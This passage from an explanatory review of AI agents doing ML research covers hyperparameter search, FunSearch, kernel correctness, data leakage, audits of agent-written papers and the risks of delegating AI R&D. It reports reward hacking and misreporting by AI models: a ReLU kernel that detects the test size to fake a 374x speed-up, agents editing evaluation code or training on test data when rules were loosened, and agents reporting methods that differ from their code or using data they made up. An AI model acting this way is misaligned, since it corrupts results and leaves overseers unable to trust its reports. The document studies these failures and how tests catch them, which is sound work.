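A deeper network or a larger batch of data needs more memory, and any run that needed more than 80 gigabytes crashed. A crashed run doesn't show how well the model would have trained with those settings. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that avoiding these crashes mattered more than trying a wide variety of settings.

The crashes also show how well each method learned from feedback. The LLAMBO method uses Qwen3.5-27B to predict how well candidate settings will do. Its runs crashed 48% of the time, nearly as often as random search, even though the model could see the earlier crashes. A model that reasoned about what uses memory, or simply noticed which settings had failed, should have had fewer crashes.

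But crashes explain only part of the ranking. A crash took less than 30 seconds and a full run took five minutes, so random search still completed about 250 runs, compared with about 282 for TPE. The agent that chose hyperparameters crashed least and scored worst, because it hardly moved from the starting settings. TPE and CMA-ES did well because they learned roughly where the memory limit was and kept exploring the rest of the space.

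### How Centaur combines the two

Ferreira and colleagues built Centaur to combine a language model's knowledge with CMA-ES's record-keeping. CMA-ES proposes settings for every run. On 30% of the runs, the language model receives the proposal, the results of the best and most recent runs, and the centre, size and shape of the cloud CMA-ES samples from. It can replace the proposal, and it nearly always does. CMA-ES updates its cloud after every run, whichever of the two produced the settings.

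In one case, CMA-ES proposed batch sizes of 61 and 133,143. The language model changed them to 64 and 131,072, which are powers of two and suit the way GPUs divide up work. It also switched every layer to short-range attention, which saves memory, and raised one of the learning rates. The resulting configuration got the best score so far in that run of the search. CMA-ES has no information about which batch sizes suit GPUs, but a language model could have learned to use powers of two from the many tutorials that recommend them, so this case is better evidence of useful memory than of reasoning.

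It is less clear how much these replacements contributed. In the search that Ferreira and colleagues examined, the language model chose 32% of the runs but produced only 25% of the new best scores. Its proposals therefore set records slightly less often than those of CMA-ES, though they may have helped indirectly by moving the cloud to a better place. In Centaur, a Qwen model with 0.8 billion weights scored 0.9766, about as good as the 27-billion-weight version. A simple rule that rounds batch sizes might have captured some of the same benefit. Opus 4.6 did improve the result, so a stronger model does seem to help. But when Qwen3.5-27B chose 80% of the runs, the score worsened to 0.9902, which was worse than random search.

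Agents sometimes outperform classical methods. In *A Closer Look at Agentic BBO* (2026), which covers a wider range of optimization problems, agents scored 0.569 and a fixed classical optimizer scored 0.451, where higher is better. When the agent only started the search and a classical optimizer called TuRBO took over, the score was almost the same, at 0.570. This suggests that the agent helped mainly early in the search, when there were few results to learn from and prior knowledge mattered most.

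A language model's early advantage in hyperparameter tuning can sometimes come from a person. *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* (2026) found that a model's apparent head start on tabular data came from the default settings the researchers had given it. The model's own proposals added at most 0.4 percentage points during tuning and no measurable improvement on held-out data. Classical search starting from the same defaults caught up with the model within a few trials and then overtook it.

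### Searching an unknown function

Redko and colleagues removed almost all the useful knowledge by hiding what the model was optimizing. The model saw only the allowed range for each variable, its earlier proposals and their losses. It had 50 trials per problem, as did CMA-ES. These are the average results for gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro:

| Problems | Language model found the lower loss | CMA-ES found the lower loss |
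|---|---|---|
| 100 invented formulas, two variables | 82 | 18 |
| 100 physical systems, two variables | 40 | 60 |
| 48 standard test functions, two variables | 26 | 22 |
| 48 standard test functions, five variables | 13 | 35 |

The language models searched *greedily*, repeatedly proposing points close to the best one so far. This worked well on the formulas Redko and colleagues invented because the loss was the absolute value of an expression in x and y. If the expression is positive in one place and negative in another, a whole curve of points with zero loss lies between them. A greedy search only has to reach the nearest part of that curve.

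In the physical problems, the model had to recover two hidden numbers, such as the size and frequency of a pendulum's swing, from 20 measurements. Good answers usually lay in one small area, and a greedy search that started in the wrong place tended to stay there. By one measure, the language models covered 22% of the search area on these problems, while CMA-ES covered 71%. Even with 100 trials instead of 50, DeepSeek-V3.2 lost to CMA-ES on 43 of the 48 five-variable functions.

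The models stayed greedy even when the prompt told them to imitate Bayesian optimization, which deliberately tries uncertain areas. In their written reasoning, they described approximating gradient descent. Redko and colleagues think that a model with no knowledge of the function relies on what it remembers about optimization in general. The function in that test was a simple bowl, where staying near the best point is the right strategy, so the physical problems are better evidence that greedy search is harmful.

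### Unusual sizes and a rare language

Redko and colleagues also compared language-model agents with MetaSchedule, a classical search tool that makes small changes to a kernel, predicts which versions will be fast and times the most promising ones. On the array sizes from KernelBench, the two were roughly equal. On much smaller arrays, MetaSchedule produced the faster kernel 65% to 71% of the time, depending on the language model.

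The researchers attribute this to language models reusing settings that suit common sizes. When gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-Coder-Next wrote matrix multiplications for ten different sizes, three settings accounted for up to 78% of the kernels. Agarwal and colleagues found that similar reuse was mostly harmless in their tests, but Redko and colleagues found that it could make a kernel up to 1.76 times slower than with the best setting. These findings are compatible because a setting can work well for most sizes and badly for a few.

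In another experiment, agents had five rounds to improve each kernel. After every round, the harness reported whether the kernel compiled, gave the right answer and ran fast. Some kernels were in CUDA, NVIDIA's widely used language for GPUs, and others were in TVM IR, a much rarer language. On the harder problems with small arrays, the share of correct kernels changed as follows:

| Model | CUDA, first to fifth round | TVM IR, first to fifth round |
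|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33% to 44% | 65% to 35% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 6% to 17% | 69% to 60% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 35% to 56% | 77% to 49% |

Redko and colleagues conclude that feedback helps only when a model is already proficient in the language. If so, trial and error depends on memory, because a model has to interpret an error message before it can use it.

Another possible explanation is that the TVM agents started with more correct kernels, so they had more to break. The TVM tasks began with a correct but slow program, while the CUDA tasks began with a PyTorch program that the agent had to translate. The system suggests repairs for wrong kernels and ways to speed up correct ones, and each change made for speed can break a correct kernel. Starting both languages from a correct program would be a fairer test. The decline also matters less to a user who keeps the best version from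 any round.

All the models in these experiments were open-weight models, and stronger ones may search more widely or adapt better to unusual sizes.

### FunSearch

The same questions came up with FunSearch, a search loop that Google DeepMind built before AlphaEvolve. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, used it to look for large *cap sets*. A cap set is a set of points with coordinates 0, 1 or 2 in which no three points add up to a multiple of 3 in every coordinate. In two dimensions, (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set. Adding (2,2) would break the rule, because (0,0), (1,1) and (2,2) add up to (3,3).

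The researchers wrote most of the program. It goes through the points in order of priority and adds each one unless doing so would break the rule. A language model called Codey wrote only the function that sets the priorities, and FunSearch scored each version by the size of the cap set it produced. In eight dimensions, where there are 6,561 points, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points, larger than any previously known.

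Only 4 of the 140 FunSearch experiments found the new cap set. At that rate, an even chance of success would take about 24 experiments, so someone who ran FunSearch once would probably have concluded that it didn't work. Repetition clearly mattered, and Codey can't have remembered a cap set that nobody had found. But as *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery* (2025) points out, any model trained since those experiments may have seen the winning program, so it could reproduce the code from memory.

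The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* also reports tests of FunSearch with parts removed or replaced. On a related problem, the full system found the largest possible set, which has 3,003 members, in two of five runs. No run found it when FunSearch did not show the language model earlier successful programs. When random code edits replaced the language model, no run came within 240 members of that size, even after more than 50 million programs. FunSearch therefore needed both the search and the model's knowledge of how people write programs.

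Codey may not have needed to understand much about cap sets. Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe the model as a source of varied, working programs "with occasionally interesting ideas". Mathematicians who later used FunSearch for other problems report in *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes* (2026) that more expensive models brought no consistent benefit. A stronger model should have helped more if the results came from careful reasoning about the problem.

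People did some of the reasoning behind FunSearch's results on cap sets. One of its programs raised a lower bound on how fast cap sets can grow from 2.2180 to 2.2184. Researchers who read the program noticed that it treated certain groups of coordinates in the same way. They then limited the search to sets with that symmetry, which made much larger problems manageable and raised the bound to 2.2202, so most of the improvement came after people had understood how the program worked.

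*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* gives a similar example from one of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, where the aim was to make a bound as low as possible. Search lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After the researchers rewrote the problem to allow a larger class of functions, all three search methods they tested reached 0.3482.

### Why one result can involve all three

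An agent often uses memory, reasoning, and trial and error for different steps of the same solution. To tune the one-weight model, it might remember the formula for the best learning rate, work out the curvature from two slopes, and then test a few nearby values.

The evidence so far suggests that most of the ideas agents propose come from memory, and that testing determines which ones are kept. The exact matches with human designs and the reuse of common kernel settings support the first claim, and FunSearch's 136 unsuccessful experiments support the second. The best evidence of reasoning is correct predictions made before running the code, in cases too unfamiliar for the answer to come from memory.

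It would be a mistake to divide the credit among reasoning, memory and trial and error by percentage. Suppose an agent solves 80% of its tasks normally, 20% without feedback and 10% without the relevant knowledge. Removing feedback lowers its success rate by 60 percentage points, and removing knowledge lowers it by 70. These drops add up to more than 80 points because many of the tasks require both feedback and knowledge.

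## How often is the code wrong although it passes its tests?

If most of an agent's ideas come from memory and tests determine which ones it keeps, the results can only be as good as the tests. A search loop keeps any program that scores well, including a wrong one that passes the tests.

Like ARBench's tests, tests of numerical code usually compare the code's outputs with a reference program's on a few inputs and accept any difference below a *tolerance*. Fast kernels need this tolerance because they often add numbers in a different order from the standard code. If each sum is rounded to three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101.

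### A tolerance that accepts zeros

For kernels that use 16-bit numbers, KernelBench allows outputs to differ from the correct values by up to 0.01. In one of its problems, the largest correct output is 0.0036, so a program that returns only zeros passes. Agarwal and colleagues found that zeros would pass on four of the 60 problems they examined, so they reported results for only the other 56.

Two of the kernels in their study passed because of this gap, although neither returned only zeros. Both were meant to compute a softmax over rows of 393,216 numbers. The outputs in each row must add up to 1, so a typical output is about 0.0000025, roughly four thousand times smaller than the tolerance. One kernel cut each row into 384 chunks and applied the softmax to each chunk separately, so its rows added up to 384. It scored as 1.74 times faster than the standard version, and the researchers treated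 it as their best result for two days. The other kernel filled in only 0.3% of its output and scored as 283 times faster. The researchers investigated it because no kernel limited by memory traffic could be that fast. KernelBench's separate check for cheating missed both kernels because it looks for calls to library functions, and they made none.

Dividing the error by the size of the correct output fixes this problem. A program that returns zeros then always has an error of 100%, well above the 2% that Agarwal and colleagues allow. Checking that each row adds up to 1 would also have caught both kernels.

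A faulty test can also reject correct code. An early version of Agarwal and colleagues' checks gave the new kernel and the reference different random weights, which made three correct kernels look wrong by 140%. They list ten measurement errors from the project, four of which they found by running the whole process on a hand-written kernel they knew was correct.

### Bugs that appear only at some sizes

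KernelBench draws five random inputs for each problem, all of the same shape. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Sarkar, 2026) shows which errors such a test can miss.

One example is a softmax kernel that reads numbers in blocks. Suppose a block holds four numbers and a row has only three, all equal to 0. The kernel should fill the fourth place with −∞, whose exponential is 0, so that it adds nothing to the total and each output is 1/3. If the kernel puts in 0 instead, it adds e⁰ = 1 to the total and each output becomes 1/4. A row of four numbers leaves no empty place, so the faulty kernel gives the right answer. In Sarkar's tests, a kernel with this bug failed none of 10 cases with regular sizes and 6 of 10 with awkward ones.

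Sarkar collected 15 correct kernels and 9 with deliberate errors of a kind that language models make, such as a missing square root. The new test ran each kernel on 30 inputs of varying shapes in each of two number formats and compared the outputs with a reference calculated in 64-bit numbers. It caught all 9 faulty kernels and passed all 15 correct ones. After Sarkar added a correct and a faulty version of FlashAttention, the test caught all 10 faulty kernels and passed all 16 correct ones on each of five types of GPU.

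The faulty FlashAttention kernel doesn't correct its weighted sum when a later block contains a higher score. In the earlier example with scores 1, 2, 4 and 3, this gives 68.40 / 1.553 = 44.0 instead of 30.9, although none of the averaged values is above 40. If the block with scores 4 and 3 comes first, the maximum never changes and the answer is right.

Sarkar reports that all of these bugs pass a standard test with a fixed shape, but this is hard to accept for some of them. One kernel leaves out a factor of ½, which doubles every output. Sarkar attributes its pass to a tolerance larger than the error, but KernelBench's tolerance for 32-bit numbers is 0.0001, and doubling the output would exceed that on ordinary inputs. The evidence is stronger for bugs like the one in the softmax, which have no effect at the tested size.

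The perfect score shows which kinds of error a fixed test can let through. Sarkar planted the errors, so the score is, in the paper's words, "not about the bug rate of any specific deployed LLM".

### Hidden inputs and a fairer baseline

The best evidence on kernels written by language models comes from Zhang, Yu and colleagues' *KernelBench-Verified* (2026). They had seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, write five kernels for each KernelBench problem, and kept the fastest correct one. They then changed the test in two ways.

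One change was to the baseline. NVIDIA's recent chips have special units that multiply matrices much faster if the program rounds the inputs slightly. PyTorch users can turn on this rounding with one line of code, but the standard comparison leaves it off, so a generated kernel could look fast just by using these units.

The other change was to also test each kernel on hidden inputs, which were the original inputs multiplied by 3, 0.01 or −1.

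With both changes, the average speed of GPT-5.5's kernels fell from 1.43 times that of PyTorch to 0.88 times. GPT-5.5 still beat PyTorch on 53% of the problems, and no other model did better. Most of the drop came from the change to the baseline, which affects a kernel's measured speed-up but not whether it is correct. In a 16-bit format where PyTorch uses the fast units anyway, GPT-5.5's kernels for chains of operations still achieved a real speed-up, running 1.63 times as fast as PyTorch.

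On 35 of the 250 problems (14%), at least one of the seven models wrote a kernel that passed the standard test but failed on hidden inputs. The rate for any single model is lower. GPT-5.5 had at least one correct kernel among its five for 98.4% of the problems, but someone who picks the fastest of the five using only the standard test may pick a wrong one.

### Mistakes, specialisation and reward hacking

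The kernels that fail stricter tests, or look suspicious to a reader, do so for quite different reasons.

Some of this code contains *honest mistakes*. GPT-5.5 wrote a normalisation kernel that calculates the variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. For 1,000, 1,001 and 1,002, this is 1,002,001.67 minus 1,002,001, or 0.67. With only six significant digits, both numbers round to 1,002,000 and the variance comes out as 0. Subtracting the mean from each number before squaring avoids the problem. The kernel's error was below 0.0001 on the standard inputs but reached 0.236 when the inputs were three times as large. AV-GRPO's version of the standard deviation uses the same algebra, but it was harmless there because the rewards were 0 or 1.

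Code that is legitimately specialised to its problem can look like cheating. One kernel is hard-coded to loop over 64 channels and would give wrong results for a network with more. But the problem specifies 64 channels, and human programmers also hard-code such numbers, which lets the compiler produce faster code.

*Reward hacking* means raising the measured score without doing the intended work. The clearest case is a kernel that GPT-5.5 wrote for ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with 0. The standard test uses only numbers between 0 and 1, which ReLU leaves unchanged. The kernel returns the input untouched if it has the exact size used in the test, 4,096 by 393,216, and runs a correct ReLU otherwise. This size check makes an honest mistake implausible. The kernel scored as 374 times faster than PyTorch.

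Sarkar's tests with varied shapes would not catch this kernel, because it works properly at every other size. Multiplying the inputs by −1 does catch it. But Zhang and colleagues keep the shapes fixed, so their tests would miss the padding bug in the softmax.

They also audited the 453 kernels that were still faster than PyTorch after both changes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 each read the code and judged whether it did the required work:

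| Verdict | Kernels | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Neither model objected | 405 | |
| Both objected | 6 | On manual review, 4 "genuine hacks" and 2 legitimate specialisations |
| Only GPT-5.5 objected | 34 | Mostly unusual cases, such as how the kernel handles invalid numbers |
| Only Claude objected | 8 | Wrong algebra whose results stayed within the tolerance |

The four "genuine hacks" are less clear-cut than the ReLU kernel. One, which could easily be an honest mistake, calculates a loss over a table of about a billion predictions but matches the target labels to the rows instead of the columns. It passes because the test's predictions are random, so the average is almost the same either way. It would be wrong with a trained model's predictions.

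Another of the four kernels multiplies a long list of numbers and stops once the running product is exactly 0. This is correct for finite numbers, because every later product is also 0. Zhang and colleagues count it as a hack because the prompt showed the model that the test inputs would soon shrink the product to zero. When they hid the test inputs and had the model write the four kernels again, the shortcuts disappeared, but a second attempt might have come out differently even with the inputs visible.

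On one reading of the audit, 4 of the 453 surviving kernels are wrong, or fewer than 1%. If every objection raised by only one model was also right, 46 are wrong, or about 10%. Both models may also have missed some errors.

### Training code with a plausible curve

Unlike a kernel, training code usually has no correct output to compare with, because nobody knows in advance how good the trained model should be. And a faulty training program often still trains a model.

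Suppose one training step processes two batches of text. The first has 10 tokens with an average loss of 2.0, and the second has 90 tokens with an average loss of 1.0. The average over all the tokens is (10 × 2.0 + 90 × 1.0) / 100 = 1.1. A program that averages the two batch averages gets 1.5, because it gives each token in the first batch nine times as much influence as one in the second. The faulty decision tree has the same mistake. The loss will still fall, because the model is learning to predict text.

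*Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to find such faults before a long run. The system found 61 problems across three training frameworks and five recent language models. Of these, 32 were silent, meaning that training continued with a falling loss and no error message. The faults were in shared frameworks, so the figures show how easily such errors go unnoticed but give little evidence of how often agents make them.

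Plumbline compares each part of a run with a reference that doesn't come from the code being tested. Some simple checks test loading and saving. Before loading a saved model, Plumbline fills every weight with an invalid value, so any weight the program fails to load is easy to detect. To test whether the program saves a model correctly, Plumbline trains for one step with a learning rate of 0. The weights should not change, so the saved file must match the original exactly.

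Testing only the network would miss most silent errors. *torchtest2* (2026) presents a tool that examines a model before training, and applies it to two collections of known bugs. The tool could not detect 21 of the 27 silent bugs in these collections, which were in the code around the model, such as the training loop, the data loading or the framework. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) includes repair tasks for agents, based on bugs of this kind, such as a pass through the data that finishes without processing any of it.

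### One leaked label in five

A program *leaks* test data if information from the test rows influences the model or its inputs. Leakage is harder to notice than most errors because it improves the score. People often make this mistake. *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* (2026) cites a survey that found leakage in 648 published papers across 30 scientific fields.

A medical dataset might have a column for the patient's clinic, with five patients per clinic and every outcome decided by a coin flip. Without access to the test outcomes, no model can have an expected accuracy above 50%. *Target encoding*, a common technique, replaces each clinic's name with the average outcome of its patients. If the program calculates these averages before it separates the test data, each test patient's own outcome makes up one fifth of the average that the model receives as input.

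Suppose two of a test patient's four fellow patients had a positive outcome:

| Test patient's outcome | Average over all five patients (leaked) | Average over the other four (correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 3/5 = 0.6 | 2/4 = 0.5 |
| Negative | 2/5 = 0.4 | 2/4 = 0.5 |

A model that predicts a positive outcome whenever the leaked average is above 0.5 is right in both cases. Over all possible outcomes for the five patients, it is right 68.75% of the time, even though the clinic has no effect on anyone's health. With 50 patients per clinic, each outcome counts for only a fiftieth of the average, and accuracy falls to about 56%.

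Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, measured the effect on eight datasets by adding a meaningless category of this kind. The leak raised AUROC by 5.87 percentage points with about two rows per category and by 0.61 with fifty. Sharma also compared it with four other leaks:

| What the program does wrong | Average change in AUROC (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Encodes categories by outcome before splitting the data | +2.42 |
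| Selects features before splitting the data | +1.93 |
| Copies 20% of the test rows into the training data | +1.52 |
| Normalises the columns before splitting the data | −0.01 |
| Fills in missing values before splitting the data | −0.11 |

Misplaced normalisation, which textbooks often warn about, hardly mattered here because normalisation doesn't use the outcomes. Each of the three leaks at the top of the table could change a conclusion, since each adds more than the 1.4 points that MedFeat gained from telling a language model which learner would use its features. The leaks also affected learners differently. Copied test rows added 2.55 points for random forests, which can memorise individual rows, and 0.65 for logistic regression.

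### Errors in agents' research code

Studies of code written by agents suggest that this kind of leak is fairly uncommon. In *ML2B* (2025), a scanner flagged fewer than 10% of 2,520 generated programs, and about 4% were still flagged after the researchers removed false alarms. The scanner can miss a leak in a later stage of a program, so the real rate may be higher.

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, flipped some of the test labels to check whether two systems that carry out research and write papers, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, would look at them. If 20% of the labels are wrong, a model that has learned the true rule perfectly scores 80%, so a higher score suggests that the system has seen the test labels. Neither system had, but both used test scores to decide which experiments to report, which also inflates the result. They sometimes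 also used only part of the data, or made up their own, without saying so in their papers.

Instructions also affect whether agents cheat. *BAITBENCH* (2026) found no clear cheating when agents fine-tuned a language model under the usual rules. After the researchers removed four rules, including the ban on training with test data, one agent trained on the test set and another looked at the test questions and tailored its training data to them.

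Agents seem more likely to edit the evaluation code than to train on the test data. In *RewardHackingAgents* (2026), two agents tried to change the evaluation code in half of the runs and never tried to read the test data during training. The count includes any edit to the evaluation code, so some may have been harmless.

Several audits have compared agents' papers with their code. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) examined 75 papers by five research systems on computer systems tasks, such as placing experts on GPUs. For the four existing systems, the share of papers whose described method matched the code ranged from 20% to 80%. As few as 42% of a system's reported scores held up when the researchers reran the code. For the researchers' own system, 14 of 15 methods matched the code, and all 12 scores they could check held up. They also designed the audit, so an independent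 test would be more convincing.

A program can also be correct while the experiment is too small to support its conclusion. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) judged that 26% of the papers by Claude Code, 41% of those by Codex and 82% of those by Kimi Code had too few experiments.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between engineering and research. Agents had six days to answer each of two research questions taken from unpublished papers. They completed all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Among other things, the agents had tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings.

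Often nobody can check whether the code is wrong. In *Beyond the Text*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) started with 188 agent-produced repositories but had to set aside 92, mostly because the data or the trained model was unavailable.

These rates can't be combined into one figure because the tasks and definitions of an error differ, and many of the agents are no longer the newest. The rates suggest, though, that checking only for leaked data would miss many of the errors.

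### What each check catches

| Check | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Varied inputs | Padding bugs, unstable formulas, shortcuts that rely on positive numbers | Errors that cancel out on random data |
| Hidden tests | Code tuned to the visible test | Hidden data that also appears in the training set |
| Repeated seeds | Lucky runs | Errors that occur in every run |
| Ablations | Changes that contribute nothing | Errors that affect both versions |
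| Formal proof | Any departure from the specification | A specification that asks for the wrong thing |

A hidden test also loses its value if an agent can submit to it many times and keep the best result. *LeakageDetector 2.0* (2025), which presents a tool for finding leaks in notebooks, counts this as a form of leakage.

POISE's best variant came from 63 single runs, a problem that repeated seeds address. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), the classical search method CMA-ES searched for a good reward function and scored each candidate with three seeds per task. When the researchers tested its three best candidates with ten new seeds, all three scored 0.10 to 0.18 lower than before, when the highest score was 0.71. Luck in the original scores can't be the whole explanation, because the three best candidates from random search all scored higher with the new seeds.

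Running an agent several times doesn't help if it makes the same mistake every time. *Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) ran four models repeatedly on 50 software repairs. GPT-5, now an old model, submitted a fix every time, but only 44% of its fixes passed the tests. In a typical failure, the agent misread the problem in the same way on all five runs, so agreement between runs made a wrong answer look reliable.

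An *ablation* removes one part of a method and runs the rest again. The system in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) first runs the unchanged baseline with several seeds to see how much the score varies by chance, and credits an agent with an improvement only if it clearly exceeds that variation. It then removes the agent's edits one at a time to see which matter. For AV-GRPO, this would have shown that rewriting the standard deviation had no effect. But if test data leaks into the versions both with and without an edit, the ablation compares two inflated scores.

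Even a gain that survives an ablation may depend on one program. Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Implementation Lottery*, selected the best programs for 31 classification tasks and then had new programs written for the same ideas. The selected programs scored about 0.4 accuracy points higher on average than the new ones, which suggests that part of their score came from the implementation. The evidence is fragile, because in one analysis nearly all of the difference came from a single task.

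Reading an agent's code and notes can reveal problems that scores don't show. When Luo and colleagues had a language model look for flawed research, it was right 51% of the time with only the finished paper and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. In Ganesan's project, agents exploited a scoring program in four cases, and in two of them the agents had described the exploit in their reports before Ganesan noticed it in the scores.

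A formal proof can cover every possible input, but it only shows that the program matches its specification. One KernelBench problem ends by replacing all positive numbers with 0 and then all negative numbers with 0, so the correct answer is always 0. GPT-5.5 used this to write a program that only returns zeros and runs 235 times as fast as PyTorch. A proof would rightly accept that program, although the program doesn't do the work the benchmark was meant to measure. Zhang and colleagues removed this problem and two others like it.

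A proof that assumes exact arithmetic would also accept the unstable variance formula, because that formula is algebraically the same as the stable one. A proof could confirm that training code calculates a given loss correctly, but not that a model trained on that loss will do what the researcher wants.

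## What are the risks of leaving model design to these systems?

Someone who reads an agent's design before using it can catch errors that the tests miss. This safeguard weakens as agents do more of the work, because people need more time to read and understand everything the agents produce. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase in May 2026. By September, Anthropic was saying that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, Campbell (2026) reported for Engadget.

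### How much work the labs delegate

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has examined this work more closely than any other outside group. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the small team behind this estimate spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team tentatively attributed about 80% of this increase in pace to help from AI.

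The estimate is rough. The new pace is 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and the estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other labs. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, and designing a loss function rarely has one.

Readers can't check most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it on the grounds that it could "accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe the redacted material in general terms. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the redactions covered the analysis of bottlenecks, although METR concluded that it had found no clear bottleneck to further acceleration. Mowshowitz infers from the redactions that the full case is stronger than the public one. That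 may be right, but METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so it may not all support the same conclusion.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-accelerated progress to give early warning. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed this threshold. Anthropic said on November 10 that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

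None of these figures shows how many loss functions or update rules the agents designed. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, writes in *When AI Builds AI* that the public evidence depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. Anthropic proposes regular figures on how much research AI performs and how well people oversee its agents in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It also plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data.

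Researchers have already observed some of the risks of this delegation, while others are inferences from how training works:

| Risk | Observed | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Later models inherit a flaw in a training algorithm | Silent faults in shared training code | An agent's flaw spreading through several generations of models |
| A design serves the score and not the purpose | Kernels and training proposals that exploit their tests | Serious harm from such a design in everyday use |
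| A design works only where someone found it | A method that did not transfer cleanly to large models | How often this happens |
| Many teams receive similar designs | Similar ideas from language models in other sciences | Many teams' models failing in the same way |
| People approve code they can't explain | Growing backlogs and an employee who lost track of the work | A harmful design getting through for this reason |

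### Flaws that later models inherit

Later training runs can reuse an improved loss or update rule, and they would inherit a flaw in it the same way.

Suppose ten teams each train a model, and any training program has a 5% chance of containing a serious flaw. If every team writes its own program, the expected number of flawed models is 0.5, and a team with a flawed model can compare it with the others. If all ten teams use one program, the expected number is still 0.5, but there is a 95% chance that no models are flawed and a 5% chance that all ten are. If all ten are flawed, comparing them won't reveal the flaw because they all share it.

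A flaw can also pass from one model to another through a *reward model*, which learns which of two answers people prefer and then provides the reward for training other models. Chi and colleagues found that, in one attempt at AI4AI-Bench, Claude Sonnet 5's edits lowered a reward model's accuracy from 74.9% to 38.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing. If this reward model favoured the worse answers, rather than producing unusable output, a model trained on its rewards would learn to give worse answers. The benchmark's hidden evaluator exposed the problem, but a team that skipped the evaluation could have passed the flaw on to other models.

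Sharing code also makes flaws easier to find. Ten teams using the same program can together do ten times as much checking as one team, and any of them may notice a fault. But fixing the program doesn't fix the models it has already trained, so a check is much more useful before the first large run than after the tenth.

### Designs that fit only the test

A design can raise a score without performing the intended task, as the ReLU kernel that detected the size of its test input did. This can also happen without any trick in the code, when the score omits something important.

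A hypothetical medical model diagnoses 70 of 100 cases correctly and declines to answer the other 30. The benchmark counts only correct diagnoses, so the model scores 70. An agent then designs a loss that rewards guessing, and the model now answers the other 30 cases and gets 6 right. Its score rises to 76, although it now gives 24 patients a wrong diagnosis.

Subtracting one point for each wrong diagnosis would reveal the problem, because the cautious model would still get 70 and the guessing model would get 52. This remedy works well only for harms that someone has thought of measuring.

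Even a good score can mislead when the setting changes. In a project that Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents studied how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score was how much of the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers was closed under weak supervision. If those two performances were 60% and 80%, a strong model that reached 70% under weak supervision would have closed half of the gap.

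Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. But the result "didn't transfer cleanly" to production-scale models, which could mean a small loss or a large one. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, so the agents succeeded partly because they had a well-defined target.

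Human researchers also develop methods on small models, because testing every idea at full size would cost too much. It would therefore be unfair to reject an agent's design just because it was developed on a small model. A team can test the design at two or three model sizes to see whether the gain shrinks as the models get larger. The RS-MR optimizer passed such a test.

### The same ideas for everyone

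Nearly half of the agents' methods in *When AI Designs AI* matched a human method in everything but hyperparameters. If many teams ask the same few language models for designs, they may get similar answers with the same weaknesses.

Most of the evidence that language models may propose similar ideas comes from sciences other than machine learning. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) describes a survey in which 6,749 scientists judged ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. Models without a reasoning stage produced a narrow range of ideas, while reasoning models explored more widely, so newer models may reduce this risk.

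None of the models spontaneously proposed a null hypothesis, such as that a treatment has no effect. The equivalent in model design would be to suggest leaving the algorithm alone, which is sometimes the right advice, as with features for TabPFN.

Evans also reports an analysis of 39 million papers, which found that ideas became narrower and null claims became rarer after ChatGPT's release. Much else changed in those years, so the timing is only weak evidence that language models caused these changes.

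Human researchers also converge on the same methods, often for good reasons. Adam and GRPO spread because they worked, and when thousands of people use a method, they have many chances to find its faults. Similar designs are dangerous mainly when they share an undiscovered fault. So far, there is more evidence that language models produce similar ideas than that the AI models built from those ideas fail in the same ways.

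### Approving work without understanding it

Theoretical computer scientists are already trying to deal with authors who can't explain their own work. In *Explaining the New Policies*, the committee of STOC, a leading conference in the field, says that AI makes it much easier to write papers on important open problems without understanding them. STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years. The committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, and STOC's public list contains 1,665.

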